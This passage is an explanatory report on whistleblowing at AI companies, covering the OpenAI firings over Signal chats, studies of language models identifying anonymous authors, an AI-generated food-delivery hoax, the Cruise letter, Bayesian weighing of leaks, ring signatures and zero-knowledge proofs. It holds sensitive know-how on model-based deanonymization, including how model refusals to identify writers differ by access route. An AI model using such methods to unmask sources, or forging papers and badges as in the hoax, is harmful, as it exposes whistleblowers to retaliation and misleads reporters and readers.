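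The best-documented search preceded the dismissals of October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that it began with a September article about OpenAI's model Astra, which was said to use a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used Signal's disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a set time, in chats with the outside researcher. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

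The setting deletes what people wrote but leaves evidence that they were in contact. Having it turned on is also weak evidence of a leak, because many careful people use it. Suppose every leaker turns it on, and so do half of the innocent researchers who talk to outsiders. If security staff find it turned on in the phone of one of six equally likely suspects, the chance that she is the leaker rises only from 17 to 29 percent.

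The three researchers OpenAI fired denied being the source of the article, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). Korbak said he was told he had used "unsanctioned channels" to talk to a third party. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let outside researchers examine its records for that investigation, so some contact with outsiders was to be expected.

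OpenAI said that its investigation found a significant breach beyond what the three researchers had described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). It gave no details. Both sides could be partly right, because a search for one leak can turn up a different breach of the rules. Balesni himself suggested a less sinister explanation, that paranoid people who were short of sleep had run the investigation badly (quoted in The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

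### Identifying authors with language models

The writing style of an unsigned letter can also give away its author. Linguists have long compared features such as sentence length and favourite words to work out who wrote a text, but this took expertise and a list of suspects. Language models can now sometimes identify an author without either.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. One test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest model, named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them. It also gave the correct username for 31 percent of the recent Reddit comments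 it was tested on. On public texts, its answers were right 87 percent of the time when its stated confidence was 25 percent or more.

The method works on people whose writing the model probably saw in training. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76 percent of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none of those by people it rated unknown. On Reddit, its success rate was 2 percent for users with no recent posts in the community and 69 percent for those with more than 500. An annotator who has never published is therefore much safer than a well-known alignment researcher with a blog. Short texts are also harder to attribute.

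Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that an earlier Claude model identified her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. When she gave it messages by a close friend who has little public writing, it wrongly named two of the friend's own friends, including Piper. A company that used a model to identify who wrote an unsigned letter from a safety team could likewise blame the team's best-known writer.

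An employer usually has an easier task, because it wants to know which of a few employees wrote something and may have years of their email. None of these researchers tested that situation, though two groups came close. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a system that measures features of news articles and has a language model compare them. Given 500 earlier articles by one suspected journalist, it scored 0.83 out of 1 at picking out that journalist's work from a set of articles, half of them by other people. The score fell to 0.60 with three suspects and 0.36 with ten. Without a list of suspects, the system had the right name among its top three guesses 16 percent of the time. The system used a language model from April 2025, so a current one would probably do better.

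In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed a model the title and abstract of a research paper and five possible authors. The model ranked the right author first 42 percent of the time, against 11 percent for twenty graduate researchers. Random guessing would give 20 percent, so the human result is a poor benchmark for the model's skill. They also counted how many names the model needed to account for half its confidence. When the five candidates came from unrelated fields, it needed 1.8 names on average, and these included the author 84 percent of the time. In the hardest version, where the candidates were close specialists, it needed 2.8 names and they included the author 51 percent of the time, which is no better than picking that many names at random. Colleagues on one project resemble the close specialists, so topic alone may not reveal which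 of them wrote a letter. The models tested were older, though, and saw only titles and abstracts.

People also identify themselves by the details they mention. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities, removed the direct identifiers and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent identified 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per person. It would probably do worse against whistleblowers, who are likely to be more careful than people who publish their own names. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two halves and tried to match them. At 90 percent precision, they could match 3 percent of users whose halves had one film in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more. A source who posts regularly under one pseudonym runs the same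 risk, since each post adds details.

Having an AI system rewrite a text only partly hides who wrote it. In tests by Desai and colleagues, rewriting cut two models' success rate in attributing private peer reviews from about 41 percent to 15 percent. On Reddit comments, it cut one model's rate from 17 to 10 percent. Zhang and Zhang had more success by first identifying the features that gave the author away, then asking for changes to those. Their system's score fell from 0.83 to 0.56, close to chance, while ordinary paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.76. An insider would also have to choose the tool carefully, because an OpenAI employee who pastes her letter into ChatGPT has given it to her employer.

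She also can't count on models refusing to help identify her. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a LessWrong post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused such requests more often than its predecessor and never identified the writer, though other people got mixed results. Desai and colleagues found that refusals depend on how one reaches the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the developer interface.

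These methods threaten unsigned letters, online reviews and pseudonymous posts more than conversations with reporters. A reporter who describes a document in her own words publishes none of the source's prose, and the Meta rulebook contained nothing its leaker was known to have written. But a letter posted online stays there while the models improve. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many of the Reddit comments as a model Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, so models may be able to identify a letter's author next year even if they can't today.

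### Why companies trace leaks

Companies have good reasons to look for leakers. The design of a leading model can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a stolen model could be used in a cyberattack. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has given staff of METR, the independent evaluator, access similar to an employee's, but withholds model designs because it says they have a high risk of leaking. Companies also hold millions of people's private conversations, and an employee who sells or publishes them harms users whatever the motive. Some insiders may also be spies, as the case of the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room suggests.

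The same search finds an employee whether they sold a design or reported a failed safety test. It can also expose people who had nothing to do with the leak. If security staff examine the phones of all six suspects in the invented case, they may find that one has been writing to a labour regulator about unpaid overtime. Even if the law protects her, her employer now knows about the complaint, and she may have trouble proving that this affected her next performance review.

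A company could reduce this risk by deciding what kind of information got out before asking who released it. Searching for the source is reasonable if the article contains a training method or a user's messages. If it contains only evidence that managers ignored a danger, the company could investigate the danger and leave the source alone. Mixed cases are harder, because the report of the failed test might also describe the model's design. An outside lawyer, or someone else the managers don't control, could then run the search. They would check the logs for the leaked file before looking at anyone's messages, and would report a name only if the evidence showed that person had released the protected information.

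This would slow the company down and sometimes let a real leaker go. It also relies on a lawyer whom the company pays, and if the lawyer clears five of the six suspects, the company can tell who the sixth is without being given her name. Still, it would be much better than letting managers criticised in an article read their critics' messages. The company could also list in advance which outside organisations staff may talk to and what they may tell them.

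### Anonymity towards the public, the recipient and the employer

Each group from whom an insider hides her name leaves her with a different weak point.

| Who does not know the name | What a court order could obtain | What a mistake could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The name, from the employer or the recipient, possibly in a public filing | A colleague mentions it, or a document in a lawsuit includes it |
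| The recipient | Records from a phone company, email provider or website, but no name from the recipient | The source uses a work laptop or leaves her name in a file's metadata |
| The employer | The name, from a recipient who knows it | A reporter shows the company the original file, or a regulator asks for exactly the right one |

The public may never learn the name of someone who complained openly to her manager, but that does not protect her job. In a confidential disclosure, the name is safe only as long as the recipient keeps it secret. Some reporters have gone to jail rather than name a source. Judith Miller of The New York Times spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to identify one to a grand jury. Not every recipient would do that, and a regulator may have to reveal the name if a case goes to court. A lawyer is usually safer to tell first, because courts can seldom force lawyers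 to disclose what clients told them in confidence.

A recipient who never learns the source's name cannot reveal it. Secure submission systems aim to keep the name from the recipient, and cryptographic proof of employment could show that a message came from a staff member without identifying which one. But a recipient cannot easily ask an unknown source which details could identify them. A reporter might therefore print a sentence they would have left out had they known that only six people saw it.

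## What makes an anonymous claim believable

A reporter or regulator who doesn't know a source's name still has to decide how far to believe them. People often ask simply whether a leak is "real", which runs together three questions:

- Is the source an insider?
- Is the document authentic?
- Is the claim true?

The answers can differ. Blake Lemoine really was a Google engineer and his transcripts of LaMDA were authentic, but they could not show that the chatbot had feelings. Someone who has never worked for a company can guess correctly that it cheats its customers, and managers may have rejected a plan that is authentic. A leak can also mix real and forged files. Two days before the final vote in France's 2017 presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked real and forged emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, and the real ones made the forgeries more convincing. Casey Newton,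 founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, recalls this leak in its article *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, written after he dealt with a forger himself.

### The food-delivery hoax

In early January 2026, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession, supposedly by a software engineer at a large food delivery app that the post did not name. According to Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim*, the writer claimed to be using a throwaway laptop at a public library and ended with "I'm drunk and I'm angry." The post alleged that the company delayed ordinary orders by five to ten minutes to make paid priority orders look faster, and that a vaguely worded fee, which customers thought benefited drivers, went into a "corporate slush fund".

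The worst allegation was that the app gave each driver a "desperation score". If a driver usually logged on at 10 p.m. and instantly accepted every $3 order, the system would mark him as desperate and stop showing him well-paid orders. It would save those for casual drivers, to keep them interested.

According to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), the AI-generated post drew more than 87,000 upvotes and about 5,000 comments on Reddit, and more than 36 million views on X. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, replied that the post was not about his company and that he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture. Andrew Macdonald, the Uber executive responsible for Uber Eats, suspected that someone had made it up. Some news outlets still lent the allegations credibility, according to Jones's *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (2026).

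The story was more plausible because delivery apps had used customers' tips to cover part of drivers' base pay, and Uber had once used a secret tool called Greyball to hide from regulators. These past abuses were not evidence that the new allegation was true.

Newton wrote to the poster through Reddit and received a reply on the messaging app Signal nine minutes later. He asked for proof of identity, and the source sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred. The next morning the source sent an 18-page paper titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling", marked "Confidential" on every page. It was dated October 14, 2024 and carried the name of Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division". It had charts, diagrams and formulas for the desperation score, and ended with proposals to find distressed drivers through their Apple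 Watches and to listen for crying through their phones.

Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first, because it resembled the technical AI papers that he reads and half understands. The source added pressure by mentioning that other reporters had the document too and by asking when he would publish. Several checks then exposed the hoax:

1. Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help him understand the paper. The source answered, "Not really."
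2. He uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can detect the invisible watermark (SynthID) that Google puts in images made with its AI. Gemini found that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture.
3. He asked for the source's name and LinkedIn profile. The source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.
4. He showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who found various mistakes. Companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, the engineer explained, and they don't write down sinister plans to exploit workers and evade regulators.

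Newton noticed something similar himself: the paper supported every allegation in the Reddit post, including those that had nothing to do with the score.

The watermark was the strongest evidence against the source, since a real Uber employee would have little reason to fabricate a badge. But a badge without Google's watermark could still be fake, because other companies' image generators don't add it. The source's withdrawal is much weaker evidence, because a frightened insider might also refuse to give a name or involve a colleague. The engineer's reading relied on experience of how such companies write, so most reporters would need help from someone who has it.

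Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) reports that The Verge, a technology news site, received a badge too and noticed that it read "Uber Eats" where a real one would read "Uber". The Verge also ran the 586-word post through eight AI detectors and chatbots. Five rated it probably AI-written, two rated it human-written, and ChatGPT was undecided, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. Even if all eight had rated it AI-written, that would have been poor evidence of lying, because an honest insider might have a chatbot rewrite her post to disguise her style.

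The fakes reached at least one more reporter, Alex Schultz of Hard Reset. He exchanged messages with the poster and concluded that the aim was to defame Uber Eats, according to Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton he assumed it was a prank. Nobody has established the motive.

A delivery app could still be scoring its drivers this way. The forged evidence leaves the allegation as it was before the post, a suspicion that some people had and that Uber and DoorDash deny. Many readers probably kept the suspicion anyway. Pixel Envy found that a post on The Verge asking which company the story was about still had no correction after The Verge's own report.

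### The letter about Cruise

In May 2022, someone claiming to work for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, sent an anonymous letter to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which was about to decide whether Cruise could charge passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco. The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* (2022) quotes the letter at length. The writer described a specific failure, a "Vehicle Retrieval Event" or VRE, in which one or more cars stopped in traffic and staff sometimes could not move them remotely and had to have them towed. The writer also called Cruise a "chaotic environment" and described a safety report that had gone unprocessed for at least six months.

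The commission granted the permit nearly two weeks after receiving the letter. In the agenda for its June 2 meeting, CPUC (2022) called the safety effects of driverless passenger services uncertain, but did not expect significant risks from Cruise's service, which would use 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles an hour. The commission's stated goals for such services included evaluating stops in a travel lane, the letter's main subject. It is unclear whether the commissioners knew of the letter when they voted.

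The Wall Street Journal made the letter public that July. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the newspaper had seen a copy but could not verify that the writer worked for Cruise. TechCrunch could not either, according to the car site InsideEVs. The commission confirmed that it had received the letter. A Reddit post on June 30 had made similar claims in similar words and complained that the commission had not replied. The same person probably wrote both, but the similarity doesn't show where that person worked.

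Cruise replied that government agencies tracked and published its safety record, as quoted in SlashGear's *This Alarming Anonymous Letter Put Cruise Robotaxis Under Investigation*. It also cited an April 2022 survey of more than 2,000 employees, 94 percent of whom agreed with a statement about safety at the company, according to AutoSpies' *Whistleblower Brings Cruise Robotaxi Service Under Review For Safety Concerns*. The survey does little to rebut the letter, because an employee can believe that her company cares about safety and still think the product needs another year. The letter's writer had also alleged that staff were afraid to admit their doubts.

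| Allegation in the letter | What is known |
|---|---|
| Cars regularly stalled, alone or in clusters, and blocked traffic | Borne out. Several cars blocked an intersection on June 28, 2022, and SlashGear relays WIRED's report, from internal evidence, that about 60 stalled that day |
| Remote staff sometimes could not move the cars | Borne out on June 28, when employees had to remove them |
| Stalled cars could block emergency vehicles | Borne out at least once. A Cruise car reportedly blocked a fire truck on its way to a fire in April 2022 |
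| A safety report went at least six months without processing | Unconfirmed |
| Employees generally thought Cruise was not ready to launch but feared admitting it | Unconfirmed, and Cruise's survey does not settle it |

The allegations that proved right concerned events on public streets, where anyone could see the cars, while those that remain unconfirmed concerned events inside the company. The letter's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an insider wrote it. A San Francisco resident who had watched the cars closely could have written much of it, although probably not the part about remote staff or the abbreviation VRE.

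Cruise later got into much worse trouble. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars ran into a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit, then dragged the person 20 feet. Liedtke (2023), in *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise*, reports that the commission alleged Cruise told a regulatory analyst the car had stopped immediately and did not provide the video until October 19. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's licence three weeks after the crash, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Federal regulators also opened an inquiry into the risk that 594 Cruise vehicles posed to pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. opens investigation of GM's Cruise unit over robotaxi risks* (2023). By January 2024 the Justice Department was investigating Cruise over the collision, according to Liedtke (2024), in *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation*.

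The crash does not confirm the warning in the letter, because the writer had described cars that stopped and blocked the road, and this car hit someone and kept moving. The alleged concealment supports the letter indirectly, since Cruise's general assurances in 2022 deserve less trust if it misled its regulator in 2023.

The commission could have checked the letter without knowing who wrote it, by asking Cruise for a list of every VRE in the previous six months, with times, places and how long each car had blocked the road. That request would have taken little effort, so it would have made sense even if the commission thought the letter was probably a fake.

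### Weighing a document with Bayes' rule

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found the 18-page paper highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to produce. Few people would do that much work to trick a reporter, but an AI system can now write such a paper in minutes and make the badge in seconds.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5 percent is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is

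odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that an unknown person who contacts a reporter is an insider with authentic material. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a reporter has learned that about one in 20 anonymous claims of this kind is genuine, and the sender of a new one includes a detailed technical paper. Half of genuine insiders could do that. When forging such a paper took a lot of work, perhaps one hoaxer in 200 would have done it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 50% ÷ 0.5% = 100. The odds that the claim is genuine rise from 1:19 to 100:19, a probability of 100 ÷ 119, or about 84 percent.

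Now suppose that AI lets a quarter of hoaxers produce an equally good paper. Even if the paper is word for word the same as before, the ratio falls to 50% ÷ 25% = 2, the odds rise only to 2:19, and the probability is about 10 percent.

Without the first source's help, the reporter then finds an engineer at the company who confirms the story. If the reporter had a 40 percent chance of finding such an engineer with a true story and a 2 percent chance with a false one, the likelihood ratio is 20.

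| Evidence (invented numbers) | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown person makes contact | none | 1:19 | 5% |
| Sends a detailed paper, when forgery is hard | 100 | 100:19 | 84% |
| Sends the same paper, when forgery is easy | 2 | 2:19 | 10% |
| An independent second source confirms it, when forgery is easy | 20 | 40:19 | 68% |

The last step depends heavily on the second source being independent. If the engineer had merely read the Reddit post and found it plausible, the ratio might be 3 and the probability would reach only 24 percent. If the second source were another reporter holding the same forged paper, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would not change. Independence mattered here because the hoaxer had sent material to several newsrooms. If they had all published, readers might have counted several confirmations of a single fake.

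Evidence against a source works the same way. If one in 100 genuine insiders would send an AI-generated badge, and half of all hoaxers would, the watermark has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 50. It would have cut even the earlier probability of 84 percent to about 10 percent. Refusing to give a name is much weaker evidence. If 60 percent of genuine insiders and 95 percent of hoaxers would refuse, a refusal lowers a probability of 10 percent only to about 7 percent.

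Easier forgery also lowers the initial odds that a claim is genuine, because more people attempt hoaxes. With ten times as many hoaxers and the same number of genuine insiders, the odds before any evidence would be 1:190. The paper and the second source would then raise the probability to only about 17 percent. Reporters can protect themselves by demanding more proof of identity, but this puts honest insiders at greater risk. The hoaxer told Newton that other news organisations had asked for more personal information than he was willing to risk sharing, and a genuine whistleblower might have said the same.

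The calculation covers only the source and the document. If one in five genuine insiders misunderstands what she has seen, a 68 percent chance that the source is genuine becomes about a 54 percent chance that she is both genuine and right.

### How a ring signature works

Some cryptographic methods can show that a message came from somebody at a company without showing who. *How to Leak a Secret*, a 2001 paper by the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, introduced one of them, the ring signature. Its example is Bob, a cabinet minister who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. If he signs the message with an ordinary digital signature, the journalist learns his name. If he sends it unsigned, the journalist has no reason to think a minister wrote it. A ring signature would prove that a cabinet member signed the message without revealing which one.

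In this method, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a number, and a secret key, which is the only practical way to unscramble it. In a toy example, three invented employees, Ana, Ben and Cleo, have the public keys 5, 7 and 11. Anyone can scramble a number by raising it to the power of a public key, dividing by 95 and keeping the remainder. Ben's secret key is 31, and repeating these steps with 31 as the power unscrambles a number that was scrambled with his public key. Ben wants to sign a message that a public rule converts into the number 40.

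1. He picks random numbers for his colleagues, 2 for Ana and 3 for Cleo, and scrambles them with their public keys. 2⁵ gives 32, and 3¹¹ leaves a remainder of 67.
2. The three scrambled numbers must add up to 40, again after dividing by 95 and keeping the remainder. Ana's and Cleo's make 99, so his must be 36, because 99 + 36 = 135 and 135 − 95 = 40.
3. He uses his secret key to find the number that scrambles to 36. 36³¹ leaves a remainder of 16.
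4. He publishes the message with the three names and the numbers 2, 16 and 3.

Any reader can scramble 2, 16 and 3 with the three public keys, get 32, 36 and 67, and confirm that they add up to 40. Someone without any of the secret keys would have got stuck at step 3. With numbers this small they could try all the possibilities, but real keys have hundreds of digits. The reader cannot tell that Ben worked out 16 and chose the other two at random, because Ana could have chosen 16 and 3 at random and worked out 2 with her own secret key.

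The real scheme needs something better than addition because, as Rivest and colleagues point out, with one common choice of keys a forger could reach any target by adding up nine scrambled numbers, without any secret key. Their version starts with a random value, mixes in the first scrambled number and encrypts the result with a key derived from the message. It then mixes in the next number, encrypts again and continues through the group. The signature is valid only if the last result equals the starting value, which closes the ring that gives the method its name. In a ring of *r* people, nobody can pick out the signer from the signature with a better chance than 1 in *r*, even with unlimited computing power. Even if a judge ordered the journalist to hand over everything, the signature would not identify Bob.

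The other members of the ring do not have to agree to the signature, or even know about it, because the signer needs only their public keys. That makes the method practical for a whistleblower, but it also puts colleagues under suspicion for a message they might not have wanted to sign. *A Quick Intro to Ring Signatures*, a LessWrong post, notes that the only sure way to stay out of other people's rings is to avoid services that require a public key.

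The main practical obstacle is that most people have no such key. *Git-Ring*, a free program, gets around this with the keys that software developers use to log in to GitHub and GitLab, code-hosting sites that publish those keys. Its author warns that it has not had a security audit. Another LessWrong post, *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, finds only one real use of ring signatures so far, in the cryptocurrency Monero, where they make payments hard to trace. The post's author built an app for signing messages this way, but foresaw a long struggle to get people to use it and does not expect many Anthropic or OpenAI employees to join the kind of network it would need.

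### Proving a work email address

Far more people have a work email address than a published key. A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone controls a work address without revealing the address. The prover's computer runs checks on private data and produces a short piece of data, the proof, which it could not realistically have produced if any check had failed. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the private data.

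Lisa A. (2025), in *StealthNote*, explains how an app of that name does this for companies whose staff have Google accounts:

1. An employee writes a message. The app computes its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if she altered a single letter.
2. She signs in with her work account. Google returns a token containing her name, email address, company domain and the fingerprint, with Google's digital signature on the whole.
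3. A program in her browser checks Google's signature, reads the domain and the fingerprint, and produces a proof that it did so correctly.
4. The app publishes the message, the domain and the proof. Her name and address never leave her computer.

Google's signature then lets readers be sure that someone with an account at that domain wrote the message. She has to trust Google, though, because it signed a token containing both her address and the fingerprint, and could match the published message to her if it kept a record. An employer that administers the accounts might also be able to see who had signed in to the app. The company that hosts StealthNote can also remove messages, as *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* points out.

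A different approach uses email. Most mail servers attach a digital signature, known as DKIM, which shows that a message came from their domain and that nobody altered it on the way. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves someone has an email with a valid signature from a given domain and reveals only the parts they choose. On a recent laptop, producing a proof took as little as 3.8 seconds and checking one took about a fifth of a second, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle. But customers and job applicants also receive email from a company, so the proof has to show that the person sent the message from a company address.

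*Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes tools that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) made with Psst, an organisation that supports whistleblowers. One solves that problem by generating a unique code that the employee emails from her work address. The server checks the signature and the code, but the message looks like a grocery list to anyone at the company who reads her outgoing mail. Another tool is a browser extension that confirms that a person's LinkedIn profile lists a verified work address, without collecting the name on it. Londhe and colleagues hide the address from whoever checks the proof, whereas ASML's server receives an email from the employee, so she has to trust the people who run it.

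### What cryptographic proofs leave open

All these methods answer only the question of whether the source is an insider, and they answer it imperfectly.

A real employee can lie or be mistaken. If the food-delivery hoaxer had worked at Uber, he could have attached valid proof of employment to the same forged paper. An honest engineer could find code for a pay formula without knowing that the company never switched it on. If 70 percent of the verified employees who make a certain kind of accusation are right, perfect proof of employment brings the probability that such an accusation is true to only 70 percent.

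A ring protects people only if it is large enough, and even then a quotation or the writing style can narrow the list of suspects. If only six people opened the document Ben describes, he could name just those six as the ring. That would persuade readers that the signer had seen the document, but it would also cut the list of suspects to six.

Someone who tricks an employee into giving up a password can pass every test and make any claim appear to come from an employee, and so can a former employee whose account the company forgot to close. The company can also fake an employee, since it controls its mail server and can create any number of addresses. Londhe and colleagues assume that the mail servers are honest, which is reasonable for proving a payment but less so when the message accuses the server's owner. An unscrupulous company could publish a wild accusation from a fake employee, then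 disprove it to discredit the real accuser.

It is also impossible to tell whether the same person made two ordinary ring signatures, so ten messages from "an engineer at the company" might come from ten engineers or from one. Cryptographers have designed linkable versions that reveal when one person signs twice, but *A Quick Intro to Ring Signatures* warns that using them without endangering the signer's anonymity is not trivial.

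### Checkable details, independent sources and confirmation

Specific details do the most to make a claim believable if someone else can check them. The Cruise letter described a type of failure that left cars standing in the street and would happen again if the writer was right. Shane Jones could give CNBC prompts that produced the same kinds of pictures for anyone who tried them. But the food-delivery post did not even name the company, so each company's denial moved suspicion to the next app. Its few testable claims looked doubtful when applied to a real company. For example, Xu replied that DoorDash had never charged a driver benefit fee, which any customer could check against old receipts.

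A forger can invent details too, but each one gives a knowledgeable reader another chance to find a mistake, as Newton's engineer did. Details can also identify an honest source, so it often makes sense to share them with the recipient but not publish them.

A claim is much easier to check if the source stays in touch. In an article by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), one interviewee says that checking facts is easier with someone like Mark MacGann, the former Uber lobbyist who leaked the company's files, because he was ready to help journalists understand and verify the documents. She calls such help the exception. An anonymous source can still provide some of it over encrypted chat, by explaining abbreviations or predicting what a second file will show. The food-delivery source answered messages for a day and then disappeared when the questions became difficult.

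Several sources are stronger evidence than one only if each saw the facts firsthand. Reporters can test this by asking each person how they know and noticing whether they disagree on small points, as people with separate memories usually do. ASML and Psst have tried to build part of this into software that splits each encrypted report into fragments held on independent servers, and releases them only when enough reports with the same company and type of problem have arrived. Such a match is a good reason to investigate, but two reports labelled "AI safety" may describe unrelated events, and someone still has to establish that they came from different people.

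The strongest evidence that a document is authentic is usually the company's own confirmation, such as Meta's of its chatbot rules. To continue with the invented numbers, suppose a company would confirm 30 percent of genuine documents and 0.1 percent of fake ones. Confirmation is then 300 times as likely if the document is genuine, so it raises the probability that an easily forged document is genuine from 10 percent to 97 percent.

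Denials are much less informative, since companies deny both true and false accusations. DoorDash answered the food-delivery post before anyone had exposed it, and its head of corporate affairs told Axios that it would have responded the same way if it had known that AI produced the post. A specific denial, such as a statement that no such department exists, is more informative than a general one because others can show that it is false. Even when a company confirms that a document is genuine, it can dispute what the document means. Facebook accepted that its researchers' slide about Instagram and teenage girls was genuine but disputed what the figures showed.

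## Where an insider can report

An insider whose claim would hold up when checked can take it to her own company, a regulator, an organisation that supports whistleblowers, or a journalist. Many try several of these in turn, usually starting inside the company.

| Route | Who learns the name | Who can investigate | Who can compel records | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Whoever she tells, or nobody if she uses an anonymous line | Staff who can already open the files | Managers, but outsiders never see the results | The report reaches the people responsible, or colleagues guess who sent it |
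| Regulator | A few officials, or nobody | Officials, if they understand the technology | The regulator, within the limits of its law | No law covers the danger, or the answer comes after the release |
| Support organisation | Its staff or a lawyer, or nobody | Hardly anyone, though experts can advise | Nobody, unless a lawyer goes to court | She gets advice, but the problem remains |
| Journalist | Usually the reporter and often an editor | The reporter, through documents and other sources | Nobody | Published details identify her, or the story never runs |

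### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI published its policy on staff reports in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a longer one in January 2026. In December 2025 Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out its safeguards against catastrophic risks. The details below come from OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and, for Anthropic, from AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

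| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy, and any concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Who can report | Employees, interns, agents and outside workers | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Recipient | The Compliance team for AI safety, with managers, HR, Legal and security staff as further options for misconduct | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer |
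| Anonymity | A line for spoken or written reports that can carry replies | A reporting tool run by NAVEX, an outside hotline company |
| Independence from the legal department | Compliance coordinates, but how separate it is from Legal is unclear | Reports go to an executive outside the legal department |
| Feedback | For misconduct, a receipt within two business days and an update within 30 days; for AI safety, a notice when the review ends | No deadlines in AIWI's account, but a promise to monitor and review the system |

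In a misconduct case at OpenAI, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and discusses the findings with a manager. For a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this check is not a formal investigation.

Suppose a tester reports that a model was released with half its tests missing. If somebody deliberately broke the company's testing policy, that is misconduct. If the executives in charge knew about the gap and accepted it under the rules, Compliance could close the case without deciding whether they were right. That is defensible because experts disagree about how much testing is enough, and a compliance officer is unlikely to know better. But it offers little to a tester who thinks the executives were reckless. Compliance may take the matter to a committee of the board, but the policy gives the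 tester no way to appeal.

Under the 2024 policy, staff could send concerns to OpenAI's legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that this was a conflict of interest, because the same team would have to defend the company. A lawyer who hears about the missing tests has a duty to the company, not to the tester. The company may also be able to keep those conversations out of a later lawsuit by claiming legal privilege.

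In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had discussed the recommendations with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy.

Anthropic's arrangement sends reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer instead of lawyers, but this creates a different conflict of interest. In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. He would understand a technical report better than most lawyers, but he was also responsible for the policy that the person reporting believed the company had broken.

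Contractors have less access to these systems than employees do. OpenAI asks its outside workers to report to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, that its policy was not public and applied only to xAI employees (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

### The campaign to publish the policies

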